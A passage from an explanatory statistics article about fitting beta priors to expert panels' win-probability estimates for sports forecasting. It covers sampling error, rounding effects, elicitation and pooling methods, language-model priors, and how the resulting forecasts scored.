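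Cells with near-certain answers are even more sensitive to a single expert. If ten experts say 99% and four say 100%, k is 322. If one of the ten says 95% instead, k drops to 63.

An answer of 30% might be a typing error, or it might come from someone who thought the question was about the trailing team or from the only person who has thought carefully about comebacks. The formula treats all three cases the same way.

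### How much k varies between panels

Without any unusual answers, k would still differ from one panel to the next. Imagine drawing many panels of 14 from a large population of similar experts. Each panel has its own sample variance s², scattered around the population variance σ². If the answers are normally distributed, the ratio

(n − 1)s²/σ²

has a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, as Gregory, in *Confidence interval for a normal variance*, explains. This is the distribution of a sum of n − 1 squared, independent standard normal numbers.

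For a panel of 14, the chi-square distribution has 13 degrees of freedom, and 95% of it lies between 5.009 and 24.736, according to the table in LibreTexts' *The Chi-Square Distribution for Degrees of Freedom = n - 1*. Dividing these limits by 13 shows that s² is between 0.39 and 1.90 times σ² in 95% of panels.

Since k + 1 = m(1 − m)/s², the weight that the population variance would give follows from

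population k + 1 = (k + 1) × s²/σ²

if the small error in m is ignored. For the worked example, k + 1 is 26.1, so the 95% interval for the population's k + 1 runs from 10.0 to 49.6, and the interval for k runs from about 9 to 49. After 10 wins in 20 games, a weight of 9 gives a forecast of 57% and a weight of 49 gives 66%.

More experts would narrow the interval, but slowly. With the same mean and spread, a panel of five would give an interval from about 2 to 72, and a panel of 100 would give 18 to 33.

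The formula also tends to overstate the weight. The average of 1/s² over many panels is (n − 1)/(n − 3) times 1/σ², so k + 1 is on average about 18% too high with 14 experts and 100% too high with five. Multiplying k + 1 by (n − 3)/(n − 1) removes this bias and lowers the weight in the example from 25 to 21.

The lecture notes *STAT 515 Lec 11* call normal data a necessary condition for the interval. A beta distribution like the one in the worked example has tails about as heavy as a normal distribution's, so the interval should be roughly right for it. The interval is unreliable when answers are clustered near 100%.

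Sampling error may explain much of the erratic pattern in the published weights. Across the 21 fitted cells of the basketball grid, the published parameters give an average of 0.030 for the experts' relative disagreement, s²/(m(1 − m)), which corresponds to a weight of 32. If the true ratio were 0.030 in every cell, panels of 14 would produce weights between about 16 and 85 in 95% of cells. Of the 21 published weights, 14 are in that range, including the 28 and 17 for neighbouring leads in the third quarter. Two of the other seven come from the Beta(10,2) priors, and five are in cells with means above 97%, where the normal approximation is poor.

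A better estimation formula would not remove this instability. Chen and Xiao (2022), in *Novel Closed-form Point Estimators for the Beta Distribution*, simulated samples of 5, 10 and 20 observations and found that moment matching generally had the largest errors of the four methods they compared. One of their alternatives keeps the equation for the mean but replaces the variance with a quantity based on logarithms. It simplifies to

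k = 1/(covariance of x and ln(x/(1 − x)))

where x runs over the answers and the covariance uses the divisor n. For the 14 answers, this also gives 25. With the 30% answer, it gives 11, compared with 9 from moment matching. Their simulations used much more widely spread distributions than a typical sports panel, with α and β no higher than 3, so moment matching probably loses less accuracy here.

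### Answers of 99% and 100%

People usually give probabilities in whole percentages. An expert who believes 99.4% says 99%, and one who believes 99.6% says 100%. If a panel has seven of each, the mean is 0.995, the variance is 0.000027, and the fitted prior is about Beta(183, 0.9). This prior has the weight of about 184 observations, a figure that comes from rounding a trivial difference of opinion.

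The weight also depends heavily on how many experts round up.

| Experts who say 99% | Experts who say 100% | Prior | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | Beta(99, 0.07) | 99 |
| 7 | 7 | Beta(183, 0.9) | 184 |
| 10 | 4 | Beta(319, 2.3) | 322 |
| 13 | 1 | Beta(1275, 12) | 1,287 |

The weight k also depends on the size of the rounding step. If the seven lower answers were 95%, as they might be on a form with steps of five points, k would be 35. If they were 99.9%, it would be about 1,860. For a panel split evenly between 100% and the next answer down, k is roughly inversely proportional to the step, so it mostly reflects the design of the form.

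The published basketball grid has two priors of this kind, Beta(328,2) and Beta(167,1). Both have a mean of 99.4%, but one counts for 330 games and the other for 168. A small difference in the panel's answers could explain this. For example, eight answers of 99% and six of 100% give k = 214, and changing one of the 99% answers to 98% lowers k to 158.

Such weights matter if the experts are slightly too confident. With the Beta(183, 0.9) prior and a record of 95 wins in 100 games, the forecast is 97.9%. That leaves the trailing team a 2.1% chance, less than half the 5% rate at which trailing teams came back.

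### Parameters rounded to whole numbers

Maddox and colleagues publish whole-number parameters, which adds another rounding error. For leads above 28 points, their college football grid has Beta(59,1) in the first quarter and Beta(44,1) in the second. The prior mean for the leading team's chance of winning falls from 98.3% to 97.8%, although its opponent has less time to catch up. The mean rises to 99.2% in the third quarter.

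Rounding β could account for the fall. Both cells print β as 1, but if it was 1.2 in the first quarter and 0.8 in the second, the means would be 98.0% and 98.2%, in the expected order. If α was rounded too, the first-quarter mean could be anywhere from 97.5% to 99.2% and the second-quarter mean from 96.7% to 98.9%.

The fall might also be real. It is only 0.56 percentage points, which a single expert could produce by answering eight points lower for the second quarter than for the first. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without the individual answers.

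Rounding has little effect on the prior weight in these cells but a large effect on the trailing team's chance, which could be as low as 0.8% or as high as 2.5% in the first quarter. Reporting one or two decimal places would have avoided the problem.

### When the formula fails

When all the answers are the same, the variance is zero and the formula divides by it. A program may stop with an error, which is the safer result. But rounding can leave a variance of about 10⁻³² instead of zero, and the program then returns an enormous weight without warning.

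A panel that answers only 0% or 100%, with at least one of each, causes a different failure. If the mean is m, the squared distances from it add up to n · m(1 − m), so

s² = m(1 − m) · n/(n − 1)

k = (n − 1)/n − 1 = −1/n

The weight is −1/n however the panel splits. Dividing by n instead of n − 1 in the variance would make the weight zero, which doesn't give a proper distribution either.

In a panel of 14, only answers this extreme can make k negative, but in a smaller panel, less extreme answers can too. If two experts say 10% and 90%, the variance is 0.32, m(1 − m) is 0.25 and k is −0.22.

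In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) fit beta distributions with the same formulas and give rules for these cases. They study how confident a language model's answer sounds to a reader, based on phrases such as "probably". Three language models each score an answer three times, giving nine scores between 0 and 1. When the variance is zero or too large, they keep the mean of the scores and set the weight to the number of scores. They then raise any parameter below 0.000001 to that value. Nine scores of 0.8 give Beta(7.2, 1.8), and nine scores of 1 give Beta(9, 0.000001).

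For a sports panel, the rule would count each expert as one game. If all 14 said 73%, the prior would be Beta(10.2, 3.8). That weight is reasonable, but the rule makes perfect agreement count for much less than near-perfect agreement. Nine scores of 0.80 get a weight of 9, but if one of them is changed to 0.81, the ordinary formula applies and gives a weight of about 14,300.

The rule is harder to defend when the variance is too large, because Yeh and colleagues justify the weight by the consistency of the scores. Six scores of 1 and three of 0 are as inconsistent as scores with a mean of two thirds can be, yet the rule gives them Beta(6,3), the same prior as nine identical scores of two thirds.

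*Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (2026), which fits beta distributions to a neural network's uncertain predictions, has a more sensible rule for this case. When the variance is too large, the paper reduces it to slightly less than m(1 − m), which makes k slightly more than zero. If ten panelists answered 100% and four answered 0%, the prior would have almost no influence once results came in. After one win in ten games, the forecast would be about 10%, compared with 46% under the rule of Yeh and colleagues.

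### Repairs

A forecaster can limit these problems in several ways. The table shows the prior weight that each method would give for four invented panels of 14.

| Repair | Worked example | One answer moved to 30% | Seven at 99%, seven at 100% | All at 73% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 9 | 184 | No solution |
| Cap k at 50 | 25 | 9 | 50 | 50 |
| Minimum standard deviation of 2 points | 25 | 9 | 11 | 492 |
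| Drop the highest and lowest answers | 41 | 41 | 181 | No solution |
| Match moments on the log-odds scale | 22 | 11 | No solution | No solution |
| One weight for all cells | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |

**Capping k.** The forecaster keeps the panel's mean and lowers any weight above a chosen limit to that limit. With a cap of 50, Beta(328,2) becomes Beta(49.7, 0.3). The forecast for a state with no games stays at 99.4%, but after 95 wins in 100 games it is 96.5% instead of 98.4%. A cap assumes that the panel's knowledge is never worth more than the chosen number of games, and that number can't be worked out from the panel's answers. It also doesn't correct weights that are too low.

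**A minimum variance** assumes that no panel can know a probability more precisely than some margin. A cap on k also sets a minimum variance, m(1 − m)/(cap + 1), which shrinks as the mean m approaches 0 or 1. A cap of 50 corresponds to a standard deviation of 6.2 percentage points at a mean of 73%, and 1.0 points at 99.5%. A fixed minimum standard deviation of two points is too small to prevent a weight of 492 at a mean of 73%, and too large for any beta distribution to fit at a mean above 99.96%. A cap is therefore the better choice.

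**Trimming.** Dropping the highest and lowest answers removes the effect of the 30% answer, since the remaining 12 answers are the same in both cases. But the weight rises to 41 even when there was no outlier, because the extremes of any panel account for much of its spread. Trimming also assumes that the most extreme answers are mistakes. It is better to ask the expert, as Murray and colleagues did in the cybersecurity workshop before they excluded anyone.

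**Log-odds.** The forecaster converts each answer x to ln(x/(1 − x)) and finds the beta distribution whose log-odds have the same mean and variance. This assumes that experts' errors multiply the odds by some factor rather than shift the probability by percentage points, which is more natural near 0 and 1. The method reduces the outlier's influence only slightly. An answer of 100% also has infinite log-odds. Replacing it with 99.9% or 99.99% makes the calculation possible, but the choice affects the result. For the panel split between 99% and 100%, averaging the log-odds gives the trailing team a 0.32% chance if 100% becomes 99.9% and a 0.10% chance if it becomes 99.99%.

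Much of the variation in k is sampling error, so the panel's answers to other questions can help estimate k for a given cell. This requires an assumption about what the cells have in common. Alexander and Mortveit give their simulated experts the same disagreement variance for every item, but that assumption fails when the mean is near 0 or 1. The basketball experts' answers typically have a standard deviation of 8.5 points at a mean of 73%, but the same standard deviation at a mean of 99.4% would make k negative.

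A common weight avoids that problem because the spread then narrows as the mean approaches 0 or 1. The figure of 32 in the table comes from the average of s²/(m(1 − m)) in the basketball grid. Using it for every cell more than doubles the weight of the Beta(10,2) priors and cuts that of Beta(328,2) by 90%. A common weight would be wrong if the experts know more about some cells than others, which seems likely for large leads late in a game.

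Beta regression is a compromise that treats each answer as a draw from a beta distribution whose mean and weight both change smoothly with the conditions, such as time and lead. *Improved estimators for a general class of beta regression models* (2008) describes this type of model and corrects the small-sample bias of its maximum likelihood estimates. The 21 fitted basketball cells contain 294 answers, which should be enough to estimate a few coefficients for the weight. But the ordinary model would treat these answers as independent, even though they come from only 14 people, each of whom probably has a similar bias in every cell.

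Answers of exactly 100% need a further extension, because the ordinary model allows only values strictly between 0 and 1. *Inflated Beta Distributions* (2007) gives the values 0 and 1 their own probabilities and uses a beta distribution for the rest. In its simulations, the estimated weight was too high in small samples, and a moment-based estimator was much more biased than maximum likelihood. An answer of 100% may also be 99.6% rounded up, in which case giving it a probability of its own would model the experts' rounding habits instead of their beliefs about the game.

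## Other ways to build a prior from a panel

All these repairs use one probability estimate from each expert, so the forecaster has to set the prior's weight from the spread of the estimates or from an outside assumption such as a cap. The forecaster can instead ask the experts how sure they are, but those questions are harder to answer, and the forecaster then has to combine several distributions into one.

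### Asking each expert for a distribution

The smallest change is to ask each expert for a standard deviation as well as a mean and convert both to a beta prior with the moment-matching formulas. Penn's R package, bayprior, does this. In its example, a mean of 35% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points give Beta(7.6, 14.1), with k = 21.75. The package also plots the curve and shows a 95% interval, here 17% to 56%, so the expert can check whether the prior looks right.

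With this extra number, the formula no longer fails when all the experts answer 35%, and an expert who knows little can say so. But the weight still depends heavily on the standard deviation. A standard deviation of 8 points would give k = 34.5 and one of 12 points would give 14.8, and few people could say which describes their belief. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (Pitcan, 2026) cites an experiment by Goldstein and Rothschild in which people did better when they built a whole distribution on a screen and a computer calculated its summaries than when they stated the summaries themselves.

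Quantile questions avoid asking the expert for a standard deviation. The expert instead gives a lower quartile, a median and an upper quartile, which have a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of being too high. According to *Re-examining informative prior elicitation*, Staël von Holstein used these three numbers to obtain beta priors in 1971. A basketball expert whose belief matched Beta(19,7) would give a median of about 74% and quartiles of about 68% and 79%.

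A beta distribution has only two parameters, so it usually can't match three quantiles exactly. The common solution, as Pitcan explains, is to choose the parameters that minimize the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and those of the fitted curve. One expert in Penn's examples gives the response rate a 25% chance of being below 20%, a 60% chance of being below 35% and an 80% chance of being below 50%. Beta(2,4) comes close, with 26%, 57% and 81%. A large remaining gap would suggest that a beta distribution doesn't suit the expert's belief. Moment matching can't reveal this, because it always fits the mean and variance exactly.

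In the roulette method, the expert builds a histogram by placing chips in bins. Suppose a basketball expert has 20 chips, each worth 5% of the probability, and puts two in the bin for 50–60%, five in 60–70%, nine in 70–80% and four in 80–90%. If each chip counts as the middle of its bin, the mean is 72.5%, the standard deviation is 8.9 percentage points and the prior is Beta(17.6, 6.7), with k = 24. Moving the two lowest chips up one bin raises k to 36. Bins ten percentage points wide are also useless for a 15-point lead late in a game, because all 20 chips would go into the last bin.

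Falconer and colleagues point out that experts tend to spread probability too evenly over the categories in front of them, which would make a roulette prior too wide. They also note that software can fit the wrong kind of curve. In their example, an online tool fitted a gamma distribution to chips for the probability of a blood clot, even though a gamma distribution allows values above 100%.

Pitcan proposes asking the expert for plausible values and a rating of how plausible each one is, then fitting the curve's height to the ratings. By his calculations, using the ratings is better than using the values alone as long as the ratings' typical error is below roughly 60%. People who are bad at judging probabilities might manage that, but, like the others in this group, the method takes the expert's stated confidence at face value. If experts' errors are about 2.1 times as large as they think,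 as the intervals with 65% coverage suggested, then k + 1 is about 4.4 times too high, and the prior from bayprior's example should have a weight of about 4 instead of 22.

### Asking about imaginary games

Experts may find it easier to think about results than about a distribution of probabilities. *Assessment of a Beta Prior Distribution* (Chaloner and Duncan, 1983) describes a computer program that asks about the number of successes in future trials. The expert first gives the most likely number, and the program uses further questions and feedback to find α and β.

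A little algebra shows how such answers can determine a prior. If p has a Beta(α, β) distribution, the chances of x + 1 wins and x wins in N games have the ratio

P(x + 1)/P(x) = (N − x)(α + x) / ((x + 1)(β + N − x − 1))

Two ratios give two linear equations for α and β. Suppose an expert thinks that a team with a certain lead will most likely win 15 of 20 games, that 14 wins are 91% as likely as 15, and that 16 wins are 97% as likely. The solution is Beta(17.6, 6.5), with k = 24. Few people can judge relative chances finely enough for this method, since an answer of 90% instead of 97% would give Beta(66, 24), with k = 91.

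Gavasakar (1988), in *A Comparison of Two Elicitation Methods for a Prior Distribution*, tested Chaloner and Duncan's method against one based on an idea of the statistician I. J. Good, the device of imaginary results. In its simplest form, the expert gives a probability, hears an invented result, and says how it would change the answer. If the first answer is m and the answer after n straight wins is m′, the updating rule for a beta prior gives

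k = n(1 − m′)/(m′ − m)

An expert who goes from 73% to 81% after ten wins gets k = 24, and one who goes only to 80% gets k = 29. An expert who tends to revise too little will therefore get a prior with too much weight.

Gavasakar simulated experts who make errors in their answers and found that Chaloner and Duncan's method was more sensitive to them. That ranking depends on the errors the simulation assumes. In both examples above, a one-point error changes k by four or five, so the better method is the one whose questions people answer more accurately, which can only be determined by testing real experts.

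Falconer and colleagues describe a graphical version in which the expert doesn't have to give an uncertainty figure. The expert first learns what samples from different distributions look like, then picks the histograms that resemble the data he or she expects. A program builds the prior from these choices.

The most direct approach is to ask experts for pseudo-wins and pseudo-losses. *Probabilities from Experts*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, suggests that experts give a pair ⟨n,m⟩, as if they had seen n successes in m trials. The pairs ⟨2,3⟩, ⟨20,30⟩ and ⟨2000,3000⟩ all mean a probability of two thirds, but a few observed results would outweigh the first and hardly affect the last. This solves the coin problem, because someone who knows nothing about a bent coin can say one head in two tosses, while someone holding an ordinary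 coin can say 500 in 1,000.

The textbook combines experts by adding their counts, which assumes that each has seen different evidence. If 14 experts each answered 19 wins in 26 games, the sum would be Beta(266, 98), with a weight of 364. The 14 invented answers got the same weight when their errors were treated as independent. Averaging the counts would give Beta(19, 7), which is more sensible for experts who have watched the same games.

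Both rules give the most influence to whoever claims the most experience. If 13 experts answered 15 in 20 and one answered 500 in 1,000, the combined mean would be 55%, although 13 of the 14 estimated 75%. Limiting the number of games anyone may claim would reduce this problem.

### Pooling the distributions

Once each expert has a distribution, there are two standard ways to combine them without further discussion. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the experts' densities, and logarithmic pooling multiplies them after raising each to the power of its weight:

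linear: f(p) = w₁f₁(p) + … + wₙfₙ(p)

logarithmic: f(p) ∝ f₁(p)^w₁ × … × fₙ(p)^wₙ

where the weights add up to 1. A linear pool of beta distributions is a mixture, which can have several peaks. A logarithmic pool of beta distributions is another beta distribution, because multiplying powers of p and 1 − p adds the exponents. Its α and β are the weighted averages of the experts' own, as Huang (2025), in *LLM-Prior*, derives. Averaging the experts' counts is therefore logarithmic pooling with equal weights.

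In Penn's hypothetical drug trial, one expert's estimate has a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and the other's has a mean of 42% and a standard deviation of 10 points. The table compares three ways to combine the two estimates. For the linear pool, it shows the beta distribution with the same mean and variance as the mixture.

| Method | Mean | Standard deviation (points) | k | Forecast after 18 responses in 40 patients |
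|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 36.0% | 10.9 | 18.5 | 42.2% |
| Logarithmic pool | 35.1% | 8.9 | 27.6 | 41.0% |
| Moment matching on the two means | 36.0% | 8.5 | 31.0 | 41.1% |

Moment matching on single answers bases the prior's weight entirely on how much the experts disagree. The logarithmic pool ignores disagreement, since its weight is the average of the experts' weights. The linear pool's variance includes both disagreement and the experts' own uncertainty, by the law of total variance.

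The difference is small here because the experts nearly agree. If their means were 20% and 70%, and their standard deviations were unchanged, the linear pool would have a weight of 2.5. The logarithmic pool would be Beta(9.4, 12.6), with a weight of 22 and a peak at 42%, which is more than two standard deviations from either expert's mean. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, chose linear pooling partly for this reason. They add that if one expert gives a range of values zero probability, the logarithmic pool does too, whatever the other experts think.

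Huang prefers the logarithmic pool because the order of pooling and updating doesn't matter. Adding n wins to every expert's α raises the average α by n, so the posterior is the same either way. Updating a linear pool changes each expert's distribution and also shifts weight towards the experts whose distributions predicted the results better. This helps a forecaster with a divided panel, because the results can show which camp was right.

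### Weights from test questions, or a consensus

Pooling requires weights, and equal weights are the simplest. Experts can also set their own weights, but Falconer and colleagues cite evidence that women rate their own expertise lower than men do, and overconfident people would get too much influence.

Cooke's classical method weights experts by their performance on seed questions, whose answers the organizer knows but the experts don't. The experts give quantiles for each answer. If they give quartiles, the true answer should fall into each of the four ranges about a quarter of the time. An expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least as badly by chance. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but it is zero if the calibration score falls below a cutoff.

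For example, suppose an expert answers ten seed questions, and the numbers of true answers in the four ranges set by the expert's quartiles are one, two, three and four. By the usual approximation, the calibration score is 0.55. If five true answers fall below the lower quartile and five above the upper one, the expert's ranges are much too narrow and the score is 0.003. Ten questions don't distinguish well between less extreme cases. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

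The other main approach is for the experts to agree on a distribution. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) begins with training in probability and a review of the evidence. Each expert then privately gives a minimum, a maximum, a median and quartiles. The group discusses the fitted curves and settles on one. If the experts can't agree, the facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer who had heard the whole discussion would believe.

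Williams and colleagues compared the two approaches while designing a trial of a new test for motor neurone disease. Three specialists answered ten seed questions and gave distributions for the probabilities needed for the trial design, first alone and then as a group using SHELF. For Cooke's method, the researchers predicted the answer to each seed question using weights from the other nine. The table shows how the distributions scored against the known answers.

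| Score | SHELF | Cooke's method | Equal weights | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the median (lower is better) | 18.8 | 14.7 | 26.6 | 2,939.8 | 26.9 | 24.7 |
| Logarithmic score (lower is better) | 34.9 | 36.3 | 37.3 | 48.5 | 45.9 | 40.2 |
| Quadratic score (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

SHELF had the best logarithmic and quadratic scores, and Cooke's method had the most accurate medians. Both beat every individual expert on all three scores. This is modest evidence for SHELF because it comes from only three experts and ten questions. The group was also answering the questions for a second time, with facilitators there to explain them. The advantage of performance weights over equal weights may be small in general. Williams and colleagues cite an analysis of 48 data sets in which the error from equal weights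 was only 3% higher.

The performance weights depended heavily on four of the seed questions. Cooke's method gave Experts 1, 2 and 3 weights of 0, 0.52 and 0.48. The four questions asked for a number of people in 100,000 instead of a percentage, and Expert 1's answers to them differed greatly from the others'. Without these questions, the weights would have been 0.45, 0.26 and 0.29, so Expert 1 would have had the most influence.

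Equal weighting produced priors with two peaks for three of the five probabilities. For the chance that the new test detects patients whom the existing test misses at first, the pooled curve peaked near 80% and 100% but was low around 90%. Williams and colleagues consider this implausible as one person's belief, though it does reflect the experts' disagreement. SHELF, which includes discussion, gave a curve with one peak for this probability, and its curves were usually narrower than the pooled ones. The extra precision may come from shared information or from overconfidence. Falconer and colleagues warn that senior or dominant members can also pull a group towards their own view, which anonymous rounds of written answers avoid.

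The study also found a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of experts 2 and 3, and Williams and colleagues cite a review in which 93% of elicitation studies had correlations of 0.67 or higher. With a correlation of about that size, the model of shared errors would give k = 11 for the 14 invented basketball answers, less than half the 25 from moment matching. Those correlations come from estimates of unknown quantities in many fields, so they are only a rough guide to win probabilities.

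A sports panel could use either approach. Common game states, whose win rates are known, would make good seed questions. But Cooke's method needs several numbers per question, and a SHELF discussion of 29 cells would take a very long time.

### Sampling from a mixture

The second cybersecurity study by Murray and colleagues, from December 2025, uses a linear pool in a larger model. In two rounds with a discussion in between, nine experts estimated the chance that attackers with AI help complete each step of a ransomware attack, and gave a range with each best guess.

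Murray and colleagues fitted a beta distribution to each expert's answers, treating the best guess as the mode because people tend to report the most likely value. The difference between mode and mean matters mainly when the probability is close to 0 or 1.

To combine the experts, a program picks one at random, draws a value for every step from that expert's distributions, and repeats this many times. Using the same expert for every step preserves that expert's consistent optimism or pessimism. Suppose an attack has three steps, and one expert gives each a 90% chance while another gives each 50%. Picking one expert per run gives an average chance of success of 43%, the average of 0.9³ and 0.5³. Picking an expert separately for each step gives 34%. This choice wouldn't affect a single basketball forecast, which uses one cell, but it would matter for any quantity that combines cells.

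The method keeps the differences between experts and each expert's uncertainty, so agreement alone can't produce a very heavy prior. It still relies on the experts' ranges. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as they arguably should. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts and averaged 0.38.

They also repeated the exercise with five simulated experts, created by giving the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 different professional backgrounds. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

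The simulated experts also differed less from one another than the humans did, and the width of their ranges was less consistently related to their distance from the group. The humans' distributions for total risk grew longer tails as the hypothetical AI became more capable, reflecting greater uncertainty about things nobody had yet seen. The simulated experts' uncertainty stayed about the same and was lowest for the AI of the time. Nobody knows the true values, so the study can't show which group was better calibrated. But moment matching on the simulated experts' answers would have produced heavier priors simply because those answers were more alike.

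### Language models as the source of the prior

A forecaster can also ask a language model for α and β directly. Huang gave Gemini 2.5 three descriptions of a coin. It returned Beta(1,1) for a coin that the user knew nothing about, Beta(5,5) for one that the user was "quite confident" was fair, and Beta(18,2) for one strongly biased towards heads. The centres are reasonable, but the widths are doubtful. Beta(5,5) puts more than half its area outside the range from 40% to 60%, which is too wide for someone who is quite confident that the coin is fair. In a second test, Huang combined Beta(1.6, 1.4) and Beta(1.5, 2.0) by logarithmic pooling and got Beta(1.55, 1.70). Huang describes the result as more uncertain than both inputs, but its standard deviation of 24.2 points lies between theirs, 24.9 and 23.3. These tests measure how a model turns words into numbers, but not whether it has useful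 information about the event.

Arai, Selby and colleagues (2025), in *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?*, used a language model's priors to predict side effects in multicentre clinical trials, and did so better than a standard meta-analytic approach. However, when Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models for 95% intervals for health, personality and labour-market statistics, the intervals contained the true value only 9–44% of the time. If the errors are normally distributed, even intervals with 44% coverage should be about 3.4 times as wide, and a beta prior built from them would have about 11 times too much weight. Hobor and colleagues corrected most of this overconfidence by widening the intervals, using questions with known answers to determine by how much.

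Asking a language model many times doesn't replace a panel. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) audited priors for regression coefficients from two models, although most of their tests used only the smaller one. The models' errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rephrased questions and the two companies' models, and the average of 20 answers was no more accurate than one. With a correlation of 0.95, averaging 14 answers would reduce the error variance by less than 5%. The answers would also be so close together that moment matching would give the prior about 19 times too much weight.

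On 18 outside data sets with 20 observations each, the model's prior clearly beat the best conventional prior on six, was clearly worse on four and made little difference on the other eight. The safest approach was to mix the model's prior with a vaguer one, with weights based on the data. For a win probability, the equivalent would be a mixture of the model's beta prior and Beta(1,1).

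## How forecasts built on these priors have scored

Maddox, Sides and Harvill tested their models on later seasons than those they used to build them. They set the priors by hand for college basketball and used a panel's priors for the NBA and college football.

### College basketball, with hand-set priors

Maddox and colleagues fitted their models to 30,789 college basketball games from 2012–13 to 2017–18, then made forecasts at every second of 10,853 games from the next two seasons. The raw-rate model uses the share of past games that the home team won when it had exactly the same lead at the same second. The probit model is Stern's formula for a randomly drifting lead. The simple prior adds ten pseudo-games to each window, and the hand-set prior varies with time and lead. The last model also uses the teams' strength before the game.

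| Model | Brier score, 2018–19 | Brier score, 2019–20 | Forecasts favouring the eventual loser, 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rates | 0.1453 | 0.1397 | 21.8% |
| Probit | 0.1452 | 0.1398 | 21.8% |
| Simple prior | 0.1451 | 0.1396 | 21.8% |
| Hand-set prior | 0.1450 | 0.1396 | 21.8% |
| Hand-set prior and pre-game strength | 0.1284 | 0.1261 | 18.7% |

The choice of prior made almost no difference to the scores. The hand-set prior scored 0.0001 better than the simple one in one season and tied with it in the other. Even the small gap in scores between raw rates and the simple prior may not come from the prior, because the models with priors also pool neighbouring states.

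Maddox and colleagues suggest that such small gaps may be real because each score averages millions of forecasts. But all the forecasts for a game share one result, and each season had only about 5,400 games. If two models' forecasts differ by one percentage point throughout each game, the standard error of the gap between their season scores is about 0.0001, as large as the gap itself. In the abstract of the journal version, Maddox and colleagues say only that the new methods are "competitive with or outperform" existing ones.

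### Adding the teams' strength

The large improvement came from the pre-game adjustment, a weighted average of two probabilities:

forecast = (1 − w) × pre-game probability + w × in-game probability

In college basketball, the weight w is the share of the game already played. Maddox and colleagues get the pre-game probability from team ratings, adding 3.5 points for the home team and assuming final margins have a standard deviation of ten points. A home team expected to win by seven has a 76% chance before the game. If the game is tied at half-time and the in-game estimate is 50%, the forecast is 63%.

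They fixed this rule in advance, so the improvement of 0.0166 in 2018–19 is a fair test of it. They applied it only to the model with the hand-set prior but expect it would help the other models too. The good final score therefore comes far more from the adjustment than from the prior.

The rule has two weaknesses. It ignores the size of the lead, so a 76% favourite that trails by 30 at half-time keeps at least a 38% chance. It also averages two probabilities, so the forecast always lies between them. If a 76% favourite builds a lead from which teams in general win 76% of the time, the forecast stays at 76%, although a favourite with that lead should win more often than the average team. A logistic regression can avoid this by adding the effects of lead and team strength on the log-odds scale. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (2023) describes a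 2019 logistic regression by McFarlane that uses the time left, the score difference and the bookmakers' point spread.

### The NBA, with the panel's priors

For the NBA, Maddox and colleagues built the model on 7,376 games through the 2017–18 season and scored it on the next two seasons, stopping when the pandemic interrupted the second. The test data cover about 2,300 games, or about 6.6 million seconds of game time. The researchers compared their forecasts with those the broadcaster ESPN publishes from a secret model.

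| Forecast | 2018–19 | 2019–20 | Both seasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel prior | 0.1663 | 0.1736 | 0.1697 |
| Panel prior and pre-game strength | 0.1568 | 0.1635 | 0.1598 |
| ESPN | 0.1550 | 0.1621 | 0.1582 |

This time the weight on the in-game estimate also depends on the lead. Maddox and colleagues tried three formulas for it and chose the coefficients that gave the lowest Brier score in the two test seasons, so the adjusted model's score on those seasons is somewhat flattering. The effect is probably small, because a formula with a single coefficient already scored 0.1622. Even with this advantage, the adjusted model scored worse than ESPN.

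Changing the source of the team ratings also changed the adjusted score. It was 0.1605 with Elo ratings, which go up after wins and down after losses, instead of 0.1598.

ESPN's score is a useful benchmark, but not the best possible. Inpredictable's *Judging Win Probability Models* (2018) reported a Brier score of 0.162 for its author's own model and 0.166 for ESPN's on the same plays.

Maddox and colleagues also scored the forecasts at particular moments.

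| Minutes left | Panel prior, 2018–19 | Adjusted, 2018–19 | ESPN, 2018–19 | Panel prior, 2019–20 | Adjusted, 2019–20 | ESPN, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.1761 | 0.1702 | 0.1666 | 0.1840 | 0.1762 | 0.1738 |
| 12 | 0.1194 | 0.1168 | 0.1181 | 0.1334 | 0.1300 | 0.1311 |
| 6 | 0.0935 | 0.0927 | 0.0931 | 0.1071 | 0.1063 | 0.1079 |
| 3 | 0.0775 | 0.0773 | 0.0769 | 0.0822 | 0.0819 | 0.0829 |
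| 1 | 0.0537 | 0.0537 | 0.0536 | 0.0588 | 0.0588 | 0.0584 |

The adjusted model beat ESPN with 12 and six minutes left in both seasons, and with three minutes left in the second season. These leads are small. With 12 minutes left, the gaps were 0.0013 and 0.0011, and the standard error of the gap in one season is about 0.001 if the two sets of forecasts typically differ by five percentage points at that stage.

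The late scores also depend little on the panel. Close games account for much of the Brier score because their results are the least certain, and they still have a flat prior with 12 or six minutes left. The panel's answers affect only games with larger leads, where the winner is seldom in doubt.

### College football, with the panel's priors

In college football, Maddox and colleagues scored every play of the 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2021 seasons. They compared their model with Lock and Nettleton's random forest, which averages many decision trees and was designed for professional football.

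| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Panel prior | 0.1453 |
| Panel prior and pre-game strength | 0.1250 |
| Random forest | 0.1705 |

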